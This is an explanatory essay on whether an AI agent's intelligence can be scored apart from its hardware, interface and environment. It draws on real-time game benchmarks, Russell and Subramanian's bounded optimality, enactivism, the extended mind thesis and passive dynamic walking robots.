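# Can an agent's intelligence be measured apart from its hardware and environment?

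## What would it mean to measure an agent by itself?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a robot, a chatbot that can run code, or arguably a rat. Researchers score agents by setting them tasks and counting successes. Cognitive scientists, philosophers of mind and mathematicians disagree about what such a score measures. Some hold that it can measure the agent alone, while others hold that it always measures a larger system, including the computer that runs the agent, the body or screen through which it acts, and the world it acts on.

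A program plays Snake, a video game in which the player steers a lengthening snake towards food. The game advances every 667 milliseconds. The program reads the board and outputs "left". On a fast computer this takes 400 milliseconds, and the snake turns in time and eats. On a slow computer the same output takes 824 milliseconds, so the snake has already moved down a square when it turns, and it hits an obstacle and dies. An engineer then puts the program into a robot that views the screen through a camera and pushes a joystick. Glare hides the food, so the snake survives but doesn't eat.

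Only the fatal turn comes from a real game. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded it while testing AI models on games that keep running as the model thinks. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) shows on a larger scale how much speed alone can matter. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 100 small video games run at different speeds. The model passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% when they ran four times slower, 48% at sixteen times slower, 57% at sixty-four times slower, and 75% when each game froze until the model had acted. For the player, slowing a game sixty-four times is nearly the same as getting a computer sixty-four times faster, so these figures also roughly indicate how the model would score on computers of different speeds. Nobody can say which figure is the model's own score without first deciding what to hold fixed.

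### The agent and its environment

The usual way of dividing an agent from its environment comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by reward. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, explain it with a Two Coins Game. In each round, the player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads before they settle. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and the environment is everything else, including the coins and whatever tosses them and pays out. The guess is the action, the settled coins are the observation, and the amount won, one dollar or zero, is the reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing.

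Two fair coins can land in four equally likely ways, and two of those show exactly one head. An agent that always guesses 1 therefore wins half the time, while an agent that always guesses 2 wins a quarter of the time. "Always guess 1" is a policy, a rule that gives the next action for every possible history of observations, rewards and actions. Legg and Hutter write it as π(aₖ | o₁r₁a₁…oₖrₖ), the probability of action aₖ given the history so far. For this policy, the probability is 1 when aₖ is 1, and 0 otherwise.

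A more careful policy counts heads, in case the coins are biased. If each coin lands heads with probability p, guessing 2 wins with probability p² and guessing 1 wins with probability 2p(1 − p), so 2 is the better guess when p is above two thirds. At p = 0.8, a player who always guesses 1 wins 32% of rounds, and a player who has switched to 2 wins 64%. But which policy ranks higher depends on the coins, even in a game this small. With fair coins, the counting player does slightly worse than the one who always guesses 1, because it occasionally sees a run of heads and switches to 2, which wins half as often.

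Legg and Hutter stress that they describe only roles, so anything can play the agent, including a human pushing buttons. They also have the agent and environment take turns, which they don't consider a serious restriction. But this removes a deadline. In the informal game, the player had to guess before the coins settled, while in the formal version the environment waits however long the agent takes. In a talk summarised in Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), the programmer John Carmack argues that AI research has grown too comfortable in "turn-based" simulations. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) instead use an environment that moves on at fixed intervals. It applies whatever action the agent has submitted by then, or a default action, usually doing nothing, if the agent has submitted none. A function from histories to actions is then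 not enough to describe the agent, which must be treated as a procedure that takes time to run.

### Programs and the machines that run them

A policy is a behaviour, while a program is a text that produces behaviour only when a machine runs it. That machine, which can be physical or abstract, is the program's interpreter. The same program can produce different policies on different interpreters. Suppose the whole program for the Two Coins Game is "return 3/2". Version 2 of the programming language Python drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers, so a Python 2 interpreter guesses 1 every round and wins half the time. Python 3 keeps the fraction, so its interpreter guesses 1.5, which no pair of coins can match, and never wins. Different programs can also produce the same policy. A program that works out a million digits of pi and then answers 1 behaves just like a program that answers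 1 at once, as long as the game waits.

Theorists mostly work with an abstract interpreter, the universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by fixed rules. A universal one takes a description of any other Turing machine as part of its input and imitates that machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other given a suitable translating program, so they can all compute the same things. They differ in how long a program for a given task has to be and how many steps it takes.

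In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, put these pieces into one formula. They write l for the program, M for the machine and E for the environment. Running l on M produces a policy, Agent(l, M), and the score is the utility of what then happens in E:

V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

The formula partly supports both sides of the dispute. Program and machine affect the score only through the policy they jointly produce, so two different computers that produce the same policy must score the same in every environment. But the formula doesn't give the program l a score of its own. The policy includes the moments when the program is still computing and does nothing, so changing the machine's speed changes the policy. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that searches every position to the end of the game and picks the best move. On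 a personal computer under tournament rules, it would run out of time and lose.

A faster machine can reverse the ranking of two programs. In Russell and Subramanian's worked example, one decision procedure needs 5 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.5, and another needs 7 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.7. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the quicker procedure scores 0.5 and the slower one scores nothing. On a machine twice as fast, the slower procedure finishes in 3.5 seconds and scores 0.7, while the quicker one still scores 0.5.

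Pan and colleagues found a reversal of this kind between two AI models. GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds to answer, beat a much faster model called Jev in five of six games when the games paused for it. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. *Reducing Temporal Redundancy for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Inference* (2026) reports the same pattern, with smaller gaps, in a test on a physical robot. A shortened control policy had a slightly lower overall success rate than the original, 95.4% to 97.2%, but a higher one under a time limit, 82.3% to 77.1%.

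### Apart from what?

We can call an agent separable if its score, or at least its rank among agents, stays the same when its hardware, body or surroundings change. It might be separable from one of these but not another.

The evidence on hardware is mixed. Muppidi and colleagues ran the same game-playing agents on three grades of Nvidia chip. The two better chips rarely missed a deadline, and the weakest failed to keep up only at the highest frame rates. At nine frames a second, the agents' returns on all three chips stayed close to those in simulation. *vla.cpp* (2026), which compares ways of running robot-control models, reports between 12 and 15 successes in 20 attempts across different computing backends, a spread that could easily be due to chance. Changing the backend may also change the precision of the arithmetic, so a separate experiment in the paper used a single machine and added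 an artificial delay.

Some researchers try to remove hardware from the score entirely. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) measures time in tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes, and calls this unit "hardware-agnostic". A model therefore gets no credit for writing its tokens faster. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) instead recommends reporting time and quality separately, on the machine that will do the job. It found that stopping the clock removes only the loss from being late. Agents acting in real time also made worse decisions in the situations they had got themselves into, and on one machine this hurt performance about as much as lateness did.

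A robot's body is its sensors and motors, and software's closest equivalent is its interface. The robot in *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) plays Atari games with the same eighteen actions as the standard simulated version, but it sees the game through a camera, and each action takes effect only after a motor has moved a real joystick. Interfaces matter to software too, though less dramatically. Aggarwal and Welleck gave a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, simpler controls, such as typing a code instead of entering it by clicking on moving keys. With the clock stopped, its pass rate rose from 29.8% to 33.2%.

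Separating an agent from its environment is a stranger idea, because an agent with no environment has nothing to observe, nothing to do and no score. A tester can only try the agent in many environments and combine the results. Legg and Hutter do this in their universal intelligence score, which sums an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

Measuring an agent by itself assumes that someone has already decided what counts as part of the agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. In an example it borrows from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person's stick may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. In reinforcement learning, the choice of boundary can change even the best available policy.

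When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed GPT-6 Astra to run code, it wrote scripts that monitored the screen and acted between the model's own replies, in one game within 200 milliseconds. Its real-time pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. Whether the agent itself is fast depends on whether the scripts count as part of it or as part of its environment, in which case it is a slow agent that built itself a good tool.

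### Three claims that run together

Results like these can lead people to conclude that intelligence is a property of program, hardware, body and surroundings together, much as a traffic jam is a property of the road and not of any single car. This claim about what intelligence is can easily be confused with a claim about evidence, that an observer can detect intelligence only by watching the whole system. Both claims differ from the observation that test scores vary with the set-up.

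Scores can vary with the set-up even if intelligence belongs entirely to the program, as Russell and Subramanian's decision procedures prove. Each procedure has a fixed quality, 0.5 or 0.7, but its score depends on the machine because a late answer scores zero. So someone who places GPT-6 Astra's intelligence wholly in the model can attribute the drop from 75% to 9% to late answers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) draws on an old distinction from linguistics between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what shows on a particular occasion. For example, a child may fail a reasoning test because she misunderstood the wording of the question.

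Steady scores would not refute the whole-system view either. Even if every backend in *vla.cpp* had produced the same number of successes, each run would still have needed a computer and a set of controls, and a defender could say that the different systems happened to be equally intelligent. Better evidence for that view would be an ability that the whole system has but none of its parts has. Van Duijn and colleagues mention a possible example, in which language models that had failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi played reasonably once they had explicit steps for reasoning and verification. Steps like these are typically supplied by a harness, the software around a model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and decides when to stop. A sceptic can reply that the added steps only brought out an ability the model already had.

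Experimenters can learn about a part from the behaviour of the whole by changing one thing at a time, as Aggarwal and Welleck did with the clock. They can therefore learn about a program even though they can observe it only by running it on something, just as a doctor learns about a heart by listening to it in a living body. The stronger claim, that no series of such experiments could ever separate the program's contribution from those of its hardware and environment, needs its own argument.

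### The two camps

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, call the opposing camps computational functionalism and embodied cognition. Functionalists hold that intelligence is information processing, and that what a program computes does not depend on what runs it. Ma and Narayanan accept this much. They say an agent needs some computer but is "substrate-independent", because its behaviour follows from its internal logic. Some object that computers are bodies too, but they reply that a computer is a Turing machine, whose physical form has no influence on its computations. They do require grounding, a consistent link between an agent's symbols and something outside them, but they think a digital world such as the internet can supply it. Legg and Hutter likewise want a definition of intelligence that is not limited to silicon or to neurons. On this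 view, hardware and body are test conditions that a good tester allows for.

The whole-system camp doubts that anything would be left to measure once the tester had allowed for hardware and environment. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) writes f₁ for the software, f₂ for its interpreter and f₃ for the world in which it pursues its goals, including its body. Performance then depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)), and a claim about f₁ alone is subjective because it depends on an f₂ that the speaker has left out. Bennett calls the treatment of software as a mind separate from its hardware computational dualism, after Descartes's division of mind from body. Bennett prefers an enactive account, in which mind, body and environment are inseparable and thinking is a process within the environment. Such a theory has to describe the whole system, which Bennett concedes is a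 challenge in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025).

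## What do embodied and enactive theories say intelligence consists of?

Bennett borrowed the enactive account from cognitive science and gave it a mathematical form. The older theories behind it differ about whether the body and surroundings cause intelligent behaviour, as a night's sleep helps to cause a good exam result, or are part of the intelligence itself, as violins are part of an orchestra. Philosophers call the second relation constitution. The difference matters to a tester, who can hold a cause constant or allow for it, but who measures something else if part of the intelligence is left out.

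### Robots without a central model

Shakey, which the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s, was one of the first mobile robots to plan its own movements. According to Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, Shakey and its successors sensed their surroundings, built a two- or three-dimensional model of them, planned a route through the model and then moved. Most of the computing went into perception and model-building. Even with the most powerful computers of the day and in specially prepared rooms, the robots were very slow. They also relied on their surroundings staying still. The Stanford Cart, for example, lost track of its position when the sun moved and the shadows shifted.

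Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, left out the central model. His robots run on a network of simple machines that pass small numbers to one another, which engineers build up in layers. The lowest layer makes a robot move away from nearby objects and halt if something blocks its path. Further layers make it wander and explore. Each layer connects sensors to motors by its own route, and no component holds a picture of the whole room or decides what the whole robot should do. To find out where a chair is, the robot senses it again. Brooks sums this up as "The world is its own best model", though he allows partial models. The first of these robots, Allen, outperformed the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation.

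Brooks concludes that a robot's intelligence comes from its situation, the way its sensors transform signals, and its physical coupling with the world, as well as from its computer. He recalls an example from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who imagined an ant walking along a beach. The ant's path is complicated mainly because the beach is, so anyone who judged the ant by its path would attribute the beach's complexity to the ant. Brooks finds it hard to say where intelligence ends and interaction with the environment begins, but he thinks the distinction doesn't much matter because any useful intelligent system has to be in some world.

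Separating the ant from its terrain matters to someone who wants to score the ant, and they can do it by putting the ant on a smooth table. Brooks makes a similar correction when comparing the two robots, Allen and the Cart. They had different sensors, and Brooks says that Allen needed much less computation even after allowing for this. His correction roughly divides credit between a robot's program and its body. So Allen's success is good evidence for the causal claim that a robot can manage with less internal machinery if it relies on its surroundings, but it doesn't show that the surroundings are part of the robot's intelligence.

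Brooks also has an evidential reason for building real robots, which is that only an agent with a body can prove it can cope with the real world. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for this purpose. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and researchers can run systematic experiments in them at lower cost.

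### Bringing forth a world

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Varela, Thompson and Rosch introduced the term "enactive" and argued against the view that thinking works on representations. The Brains Blog's *The Enactive Approach* (2017) explains representations as structures inside a system that have meaning because they correspond to things outside it. Varela and colleagues proposed instead that perceiving is a way of guiding action, and that the structures of thought grow out of repeated patterns of sensing and moving.

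The best-known evidence for these theories is an experiment in which the psychologists Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark and let them see light only under controlled conditions. Some kittens walked about, each pulling another kitten in a small carriage, so walkers and riders saw much the same things. After a few weeks the walkers behaved normally, while the riders bumped into objects and fell over edges as if they were blind.

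The kitten experiment shows that an animal's own movement helps it learn to see. But this too is a causal claim, and by the end of the experiment the difference lay in the kittens themselves. An experimenter who put a walker and a rider in the same room would have measured different abilities in the two. Varela and colleagues get better support from a device for blind people that turns a video camera's picture into a pattern of vibrations on the skin. After a few hours, people who direct the camera themselves begin to perceive objects in the space around them, whereas people without that control notice only something happening to their skin. Movement seems to be part of perceiving here, not just part of the training, although a critic can still call it a necessary cause.

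The theory's bolder claim is about the world that an agent perceives. A test normally starts from a problem and measures how well the agent solves it, but Varela and colleagues deny that problems exist ready-made, because organisms and their environments shape each other. For example, honeybees see ultraviolet light, and many flowers have ultraviolet markings. The two appear to have evolved together, rather than the markings coming first and bees adapting to them, since flowers attracted more pollinators when bees could recognise them, and recognising flowers helped bees find food.

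Varela and colleagues define intelligence as "the capacity to enter into a shared world of significance" rather than the capacity to solve a problem. In their account, cognition is a history of interaction between an organism and its surroundings, so the surroundings are part of cognition. A cognitive system works adequately when it joins an existing world, as the young of every species do, or shapes a new one.

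Varela and colleagues insist that an organism's dealings with its world need only be viable, meaning that they keep the organism or its lineage going. This standard is awkward for anyone who wants a score, because it doesn't rank the organisms that meet it. Their book's chapter on evolution mentions a family of salamanders that has persisted for over fifty million years with little change. By viability alone, a salamander does as well as a chess champion. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score, by contrast, needs a reward that can be higher or lower in each environment.

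The example of the bees gives less reason to abandon testing, because an experimenter can still train bees to pick out lights of known wavelengths and count their mistakes. The shared history of bees and flowers does show that a test designed around human colours would underrate the bees.

### Life and sense-making

Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) ties the enactive theory to biology. Its central idea is that life and mind share basic principles of organisation, and that the distinctive features of mind are enriched versions of features already present in life. Wheeler calls this "deep continuity" in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?* (2011). The most important shared principle is autopoiesis, or self-production, which is the biologists Maturana and Varela's term for the way a living thing keeps regenerating its own organisation. For example, a cell's membrane keeps certain chemicals close enough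 together to react, and those reactions produce the parts that repair the membrane, which would otherwise decay.

Varela later generalised autopoiesis into the idea of autonomy, and Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, set out a test for it. A scientist interferes with processes one by one and draws an arrow from one process to another whenever the second stops without the first. Unplugging an air conditioner, for example, stops the regulation of a room's temperature, whereas changing the thermostat setting only alters the temperature. Di Paolo and Thompson call a network of processes operationally closed if every member has an arrow coming in from another member and an arrow going out to another member.

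An autonomous system must also be precarious, which means each process in the network would stop without the rest of the network. The system can still depend on things outside it. A plant needs sunlight, but the sun is not part of the plant's network because it does not depend on the plant.

A system that has to keep itself going has something at stake. Some autonomous systems can also regulate themselves according to whether conditions are getting better or worse for them, which Di Paolo and Thompson call adaptivity. Things then acquire a value for the system. Sugar, for example, is food only for an organism that can digest it. In *Living Ways of Sense Making*, Thompson (2011) describes living beings as bringing forth significance in this way, which enactivists call sense-making. They regard it as the most basic form of cognition and think abstract problem-solving depends on it.

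Bacteria provide some evidence for the link between staying alive and behaving well. Many swim towards chemicals that they can use as food. Di Paolo and Thompson cite findings that this swimming depends on the cell's metabolism, although biologists studied it for decades as if the two were unrelated. Some species ignore a chemical they cannot digest, even though it excites their sensors just as food does. If an experimenter blocks the digestion of one food, the bacteria stop swimming towards it but still approach others. If another usable chemical is already present, they stop pursuing all the attractants that the researchers studied. A tester who examined only the pathway from sensor to motor would therefore mispredict the cell's behaviour.

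Egbert and colleagues reproduced much of this behaviour in a computer model that linked movement to a simulated metabolism. The model's success supports the link between movement and metabolism, but it also suggests that the right program can produce the same behaviour without being alive. Di Paolo and Thompson reply that a model of an autonomous system is not itself autonomous, just as a model of a river is not a river.

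They state explicitly what Brooks left vague, that the link between body and cognition is "constitutive and not merely causal". They argue that cognition is sense-making and that sense-making requires a precarious system that maintains itself, which is what they mean by a body. The conclusion follows, but largely from their definitions. A functionalist can accept that sense-making needs a living body and still deny that a chess match or a reasoning test is meant to measure sense-making. The bacterial findings do not settle that disagreement, which is about what the word "cognition" should cover.

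Enactive theorists object most strongly to scoring an agent by itself, but their theory gives testers an unusually firm answer about where the agent ends. Abel and colleagues argued that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. Di Paolo and Thompson agree that scientists usually draw such boundaries by convention, but hold that a living body produces its own. A scientist may choose which processes to study, but whether those processes form a closed network does not depend on that choice.

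### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, place the boundary of the mind further out. Their first example is Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 100 milliseconds, plus roughly 200 to select the button. The psychologists Kirsh and Maglio found that players often press the button to discover whether a shape will fit, and not just to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to exclude the same operation because it happens on a screen.

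Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to belief. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have gone there instead, even though his brain would have been the same.

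Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information in it, and trusts that information automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry at some time in the past, which is why it is there. Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this last condition is necessary, because people may acquire ordinary beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. A guidebook that Otto opened once would not meet these conditions, and neither would the internet for most people, at least as they used it in 1998.

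Clark and Chalmers therefore count tools and surroundings as parts of the mind, not just aids to it, but their reason is very different from the enactivists'. Their view is close to functionalism, because they care about what a thing does and not what it is made of. A button, an implant and a patch of brain can therefore all play the same part. Their theory extends the boundary of the mind without requiring that anything inside the boundary be alive, so it could apply to a computer program as easily as to Otto. If GPT-6 Astra writes a script to watch the screen for it, the script would be part of the model's thinking, provided that the same process would have counted as thinking had it happened inside the model.

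On this view, an examiner who takes away Otto's notebook before a memory test measures an impaired Otto, just as testing Inga while she was drunk would measure an impaired Inga. Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real cognition is only what a person can carry into any situation, a "Naked Mind", and that everything else is an optional extra. If that were right, the examiner would be justified. They reply that reliable access is what matters, that a pocket calculator or personal organiser can provide it if it is always there when its owner needs it, and that brains also fail at times, through sleep or drink. Even so, they concede that the brain, or brain and body, is a package "of interest in its own right". A tester could therefore report two scores for Otto, one with the notebook and one without.

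### Does coupling make something a part?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse a cause of thinking with a part of it. In a chapter of Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010), they joke that a pencil must think that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. In the argument they attack, Otto's notebook is part of his mind because he and the notebook constantly affect each other. This follows only if whatever is closely coupled to a thinking thing is part of its thinking. The equivalent premise is false for other processes. The heart doesn't filter blood, even though the kidneys can filter it only because the heart pumps it.

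Adams and Aizawa also argue that the ink in the notebook stands for an address only because people have agreed on what such marks mean, whereas thoughts have their meaning without any agreement. They add that human memory has peculiarities that a notebook lacks, such as a tendency to recall the first and last items of a list best.

Clark answered the joke by pointing out that a single neuron does not think either, however well connected it is, yet it is part of a brain that does. So the fact that a pencil does not think does not prove that it lies outside the thinking system. This is right, but it shows only that the notebook could be part of that system.

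A better defence is that Clark and Chalmers never relied on coupling alone. They exclude a guidebook that Otto consults once, even though it is coupled to him while he reads it. They include the notebook because of its role in guiding what Otto does. The dispute is then about how closely the notebook's role must match the role of Inga's memory. The two roles match very well if we describe only how Otto and Inga find an address and walk to it, but a psychologist who studies forgetting would notice large differences. Neither description is more correct, and it is hard to see what experiment could decide between them.

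Enactivists have a separate defence, since their test distinguishes parts from outside causes. The sun fails that test, although plants depend on it completely. Otto's notebook would probably fail too. He maintains it and it helps keep him going, but the pages would still exist if he died, so they are not precarious in the required sense.

Much of the case against separate measurement survives even if Adams and Aizawa are right that bodies, tools and surroundings only cause cognition and are not part of it. If Inga and Otto were each tested on 100 addresses, Inga might get 90 right from memory and 95 with a notebook, while Otto might get 5 without his notebook and 97 with it, because he keeps it so carefully. The notebook would add 5 points to Inga's score and 92 to Otto's. The difference of 87 points is an interaction effect, which comes from the pairing of a person with a notebook and can't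 be credited to either alone. No single figure therefore captures what a notebook contributes, or how many of Otto's 97 points are his own. Even the ranking depends on the set-up, since Inga scores higher without notebooks and Otto scores higher with them.

A tester who had allowed for everything else would still have something to measure. Otto's score of 5 is a valid result about Otto without a notebook. The constitutive claim doesn't rule this out, because something can be part of a mind and still be assessed separately. Few people dispute that the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is part of the mind, and neurologists can still study what it contributes by comparing patients with and without damage to it.

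Interaction is the obstacle to separate measurement, and researchers have to find out how large it is in each case. Walking machines that need almost no controller are a famous example of how much a body can do. The constitutive claim instead determines whose score the 97 is. Otto has an excellent memory if the notebook is part of him, but if it is a tool, he has a very poor memory that he manages well.

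### Why enactivists doubt that machines are agents

In 1991 Varela and colleagues welcomed Brooks's robots as a "fully enactive approach to AI". Enactivists later put more emphasis on self-maintenance, which is a harder standard for a robot to meet. Hitting a wall is bad for a wall-avoiding robot only if its designer has decided that it is.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, uses this point to argue against machine intelligence. Jaeger holds that general intelligence includes setting one's own goals. Organisms can do this because they manufacture themselves, which gives them a first goal, staying alive, that nobody assigned to them. People give a program its instructions, data and objective. Jaeger argues that even a large language model was given its task of completing text, and concludes that a program always acts on somebody's behalf. Jaeger therefore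 considers "AI agent" a misnomer, proposes "algorithmic mimicry" as a better name for artificial intelligence, and predicts that if anyone ever creates general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

One may object that bacteria did not choose their goals either, because natural selection shaped them. Jaeger accepts that selection shapes behaviour, so the difference must be that a bacterium's goal serves the bacterium, while a chess program gains nothing by winning. That difference is real, but it does not show that the program plays worse. A program given goals from outside can also form its own along the way. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote scripts that would react faster than it could, though nobody told it to. Jaeger could correctly answer that it wrote them to pass a test other people had set. But then the argument is about where a system's final goals come from, and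 gives no reason to expect a limit on what the system can do.

Engineers design computers to keep software and hardware as separate as possible, whereas in organisms, Jaeger says, the two are as integrated as possible. If so, programs should be much easier than animals to assess apart from their hardware, which suits functionalists. Jaeger and a functionalist could then agree on a program's score but disagree about whether it measured intelligence. Bennett would disagree with both, having denied that software is independent of hardware in this way.

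*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) takes a more sympathetic view of machines. It examines how far reinforcement learning, which Sutton helped found, already meets the enactive demands. For autonomy, it distinguishes whether a system evaluates its own behaviour from whether the standard it uses is its own. A program that learns from labelled examples meets neither condition, because people supply the right answers. A control system, such as one that keeps a machine on a set course, continually tracks how far it is from its target. A reinforcement learner goes further and judges whole stretches of behaviour by their results, but the standard is still not its own, because a designer writes the reward function.

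Rafiee and Sutton group language models with programs that learn from labelled examples, because language models learn to imitate human text. This fits training on next-word prediction, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, which by the paper's reasoning should move the models closer to evaluating themselves. Some researchers give programs internal rewards, for example for getting better at predicting what will happen. Rafiee and Sutton count this as progress, but conclude that no artificial system yet has standards that arise from its own organisation. The same objection applies to the universal intelligence score, in which the reward comes from the environment. An enactivist would say that the score measures how well an agent meets standards that are not its own.

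Researchers who want to replace that score with an enactive one currently have little to work with. Rafiee and Sutton admit that they have not turned their concepts into something a researcher could test. They do not know what would count as a higher degree of unity between action and perception, or which benchmark could distinguish skilful engagement from the reproduction of patterns. They also ask whether a software agent with tools has a body, and whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean looking after its battery, its hardware or its learned skills.

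Di Paolo and Thompson offer a procedure, but it gives a yes or no answer where a tester needs a degree, and it is not obvious how to apply it to machines. They say only that a computer "does not typically work in this way". Consider a robot that drives to a charging point whenever its battery runs low. It needs charge to drive and must drive to recharge, so each process would stop without the other. The mains supply is an external source of energy, as sunlight is for a plant. Read literally, the test makes this loop autonomous. An enactivist could object that the robot did not make its own battery or motors, as a cell makes its own membrane. But Varela conceived autonomy as a generalisation of self-production, and Di Paolo and Thompson's definition requires only a closed and precarious network. Adding a requirement of self-production would exclude every present robot, but without it some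 robot vacuum cleaners already qualify as autonomous.

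## How much of a behaviour comes from the body rather than the controller?

Brooks gave up the central model but kept a controller. At about the same time, Tad McGeer built a machine that walks without one. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990) describes the machine, which is little more than two stiff legs with curved feet and a joint at the hip. McGeer started it by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady walk, driven only by gravity. On a slope of 2.5% it moved at 0.46 metres a second.

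McGeer explains the walk by starting from a wagon wheel without a rim. On a slope, the wheel tips from one spoke to the next. It loses a fixed fraction of its speed whenever a spoke hits the ground, and gains a fixed amount of energy from gravity between hits. A wheel that rolls too fast therefore loses more energy than it gains and slows down, while one that rolls too slowly speeds up. In the walker, one leg acts as the spoke on the ground while the other swings forward like a pendulum. If the proportions are right, the swinging leg lands in time to catch the machine as it topples. By McGeer's calculation, an error in speed shrinks by about 30% with each step, although nothing in the machine measures speed.

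A passive walker's proportions have to be very nearly right. Shifting the mass of the legs by a few millimetres noticeably changes how the machine starts, and a little friction in the hip can make walking impossible. A typical passive walker can withstand a push about a quarter as strong as the one that would topple a similar machine standing with its legs locked. McGeer's test machine also used tiny motors to lift its feet, because a stiff leg scuffs the ground as it swings. The motors wasted about fifteen times as much energy as the walk itself used. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built a two-legged walker with knees that bend by themselves. It walks down a 3.1-degree slope on 1.3 watts, all from gravity.

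### Adding a little power

*Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots, built at Cornell, Delft and MIT, that walk on level ground. The Cornell robot has an unpowered hip. When one foot lands, a spring extends the other ankle and pushes the robot forward, and a small motor then reloads the spring. The Cornell robot's whole control program is 68 lines long, and the Delft robot's is about 30. Both programs issue only on/off commands, once per step.

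Researchers usually compare walkers of different sizes by their cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by the product of weight and distance. Collins and colleagues compared their robots with people and with Honda's humanoid Asimo, whose controller continuously directs the angle of every joint. They had to estimate Asimo's figures.

| Walker | Cost of transport, all energy | Cost of transport, mechanical work only |
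|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | at least 0.02 |
| Asimo | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The Cornell robot uses about a sixteenth of Asimo's energy for its weight. The Delft and MIT robots look efficient only if we count mechanical work alone. The Delft robot loses most of the energy in its compressed gas before the gas reaches the muscles, and the MIT robot carries a powerful computer that uses a lot of energy for a machine weighing under three kilograms.

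The Cornell robot's body does not explain the whole difference between it and Asimo, because the two also have different motors, controllers and very different abilities. Asimo can climb stairs, while the Cornell robot can only walk forward and, even when best tuned, succeeded on about 30% of attempts.

The MIT robot allows a cleaner comparison because its builders changed the controller and left the body alone. Before any learning, the controller's output was zero whatever the robot sensed. The robot could already walk down a ramp, but on level ground it lost energy at every step and came to rest. It then learned to walk on level ground by reinforcement learning, which adjusted 35 numbers in the controller and typically took about ten minutes, or 600 steps. Collins and colleagues attribute this speed to the body, since earlier attempts to learn two-legged walking had needed either a prohibitive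 number of simulated trials or ready-made movements.

A do-nothing controller is a useful baseline for measuring what a real controller adds. On the ramp, the robot walks even with the do-nothing controller, so a trained controller can't improve the result of a test that only checks whether the robot walks. On level ground, the robot walks only with the trained controller. The body is the same in both places, so even for this one robot, how much of the walking comes from the body depends on the ground.

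### Measuring the body's share in bits

Roboticists call the body's contribution morphological computation. *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2012) uses the term for cases where a body's shape and materials do work we would normally expect a brain to do. One example is a walking insect, which has no central controller to coordinate its legs. When one leg pushes backwards, the body moves forward and bends or stretches the joints of every other leg on the ground. Sensors in those joints detect the change, so the body and the ground in effect carry signals between the legs.

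*Quantifying Morphological Computation* (Zahedi and Ay, 2013) tries to quantify the body's contribution to behaviour. It uses A for the signal the controller sends to the motors, W for the current state of the world, and W' for the state a moment later. "World" here includes both the robot's body and its surroundings. The measures therefore separate the controller's contribution from that of everything else, but they cannot distinguish the effect of well-designed legs from that of a helpful slope.

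The measures use information theory, which counts uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a result that we already know has none. I(W';W|A) is the amount by which learning W reduces our uncertainty about W' when we already know A. I(W';A|W) is the same quantity with the roles of W and A exchanged. Zahedi and Ay divide each by the largest value it could take, the logarithm of the number of possible world states |W|, to get two scales that run from 0 to 1:

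MC_W = I(W';W|A) / log |W|

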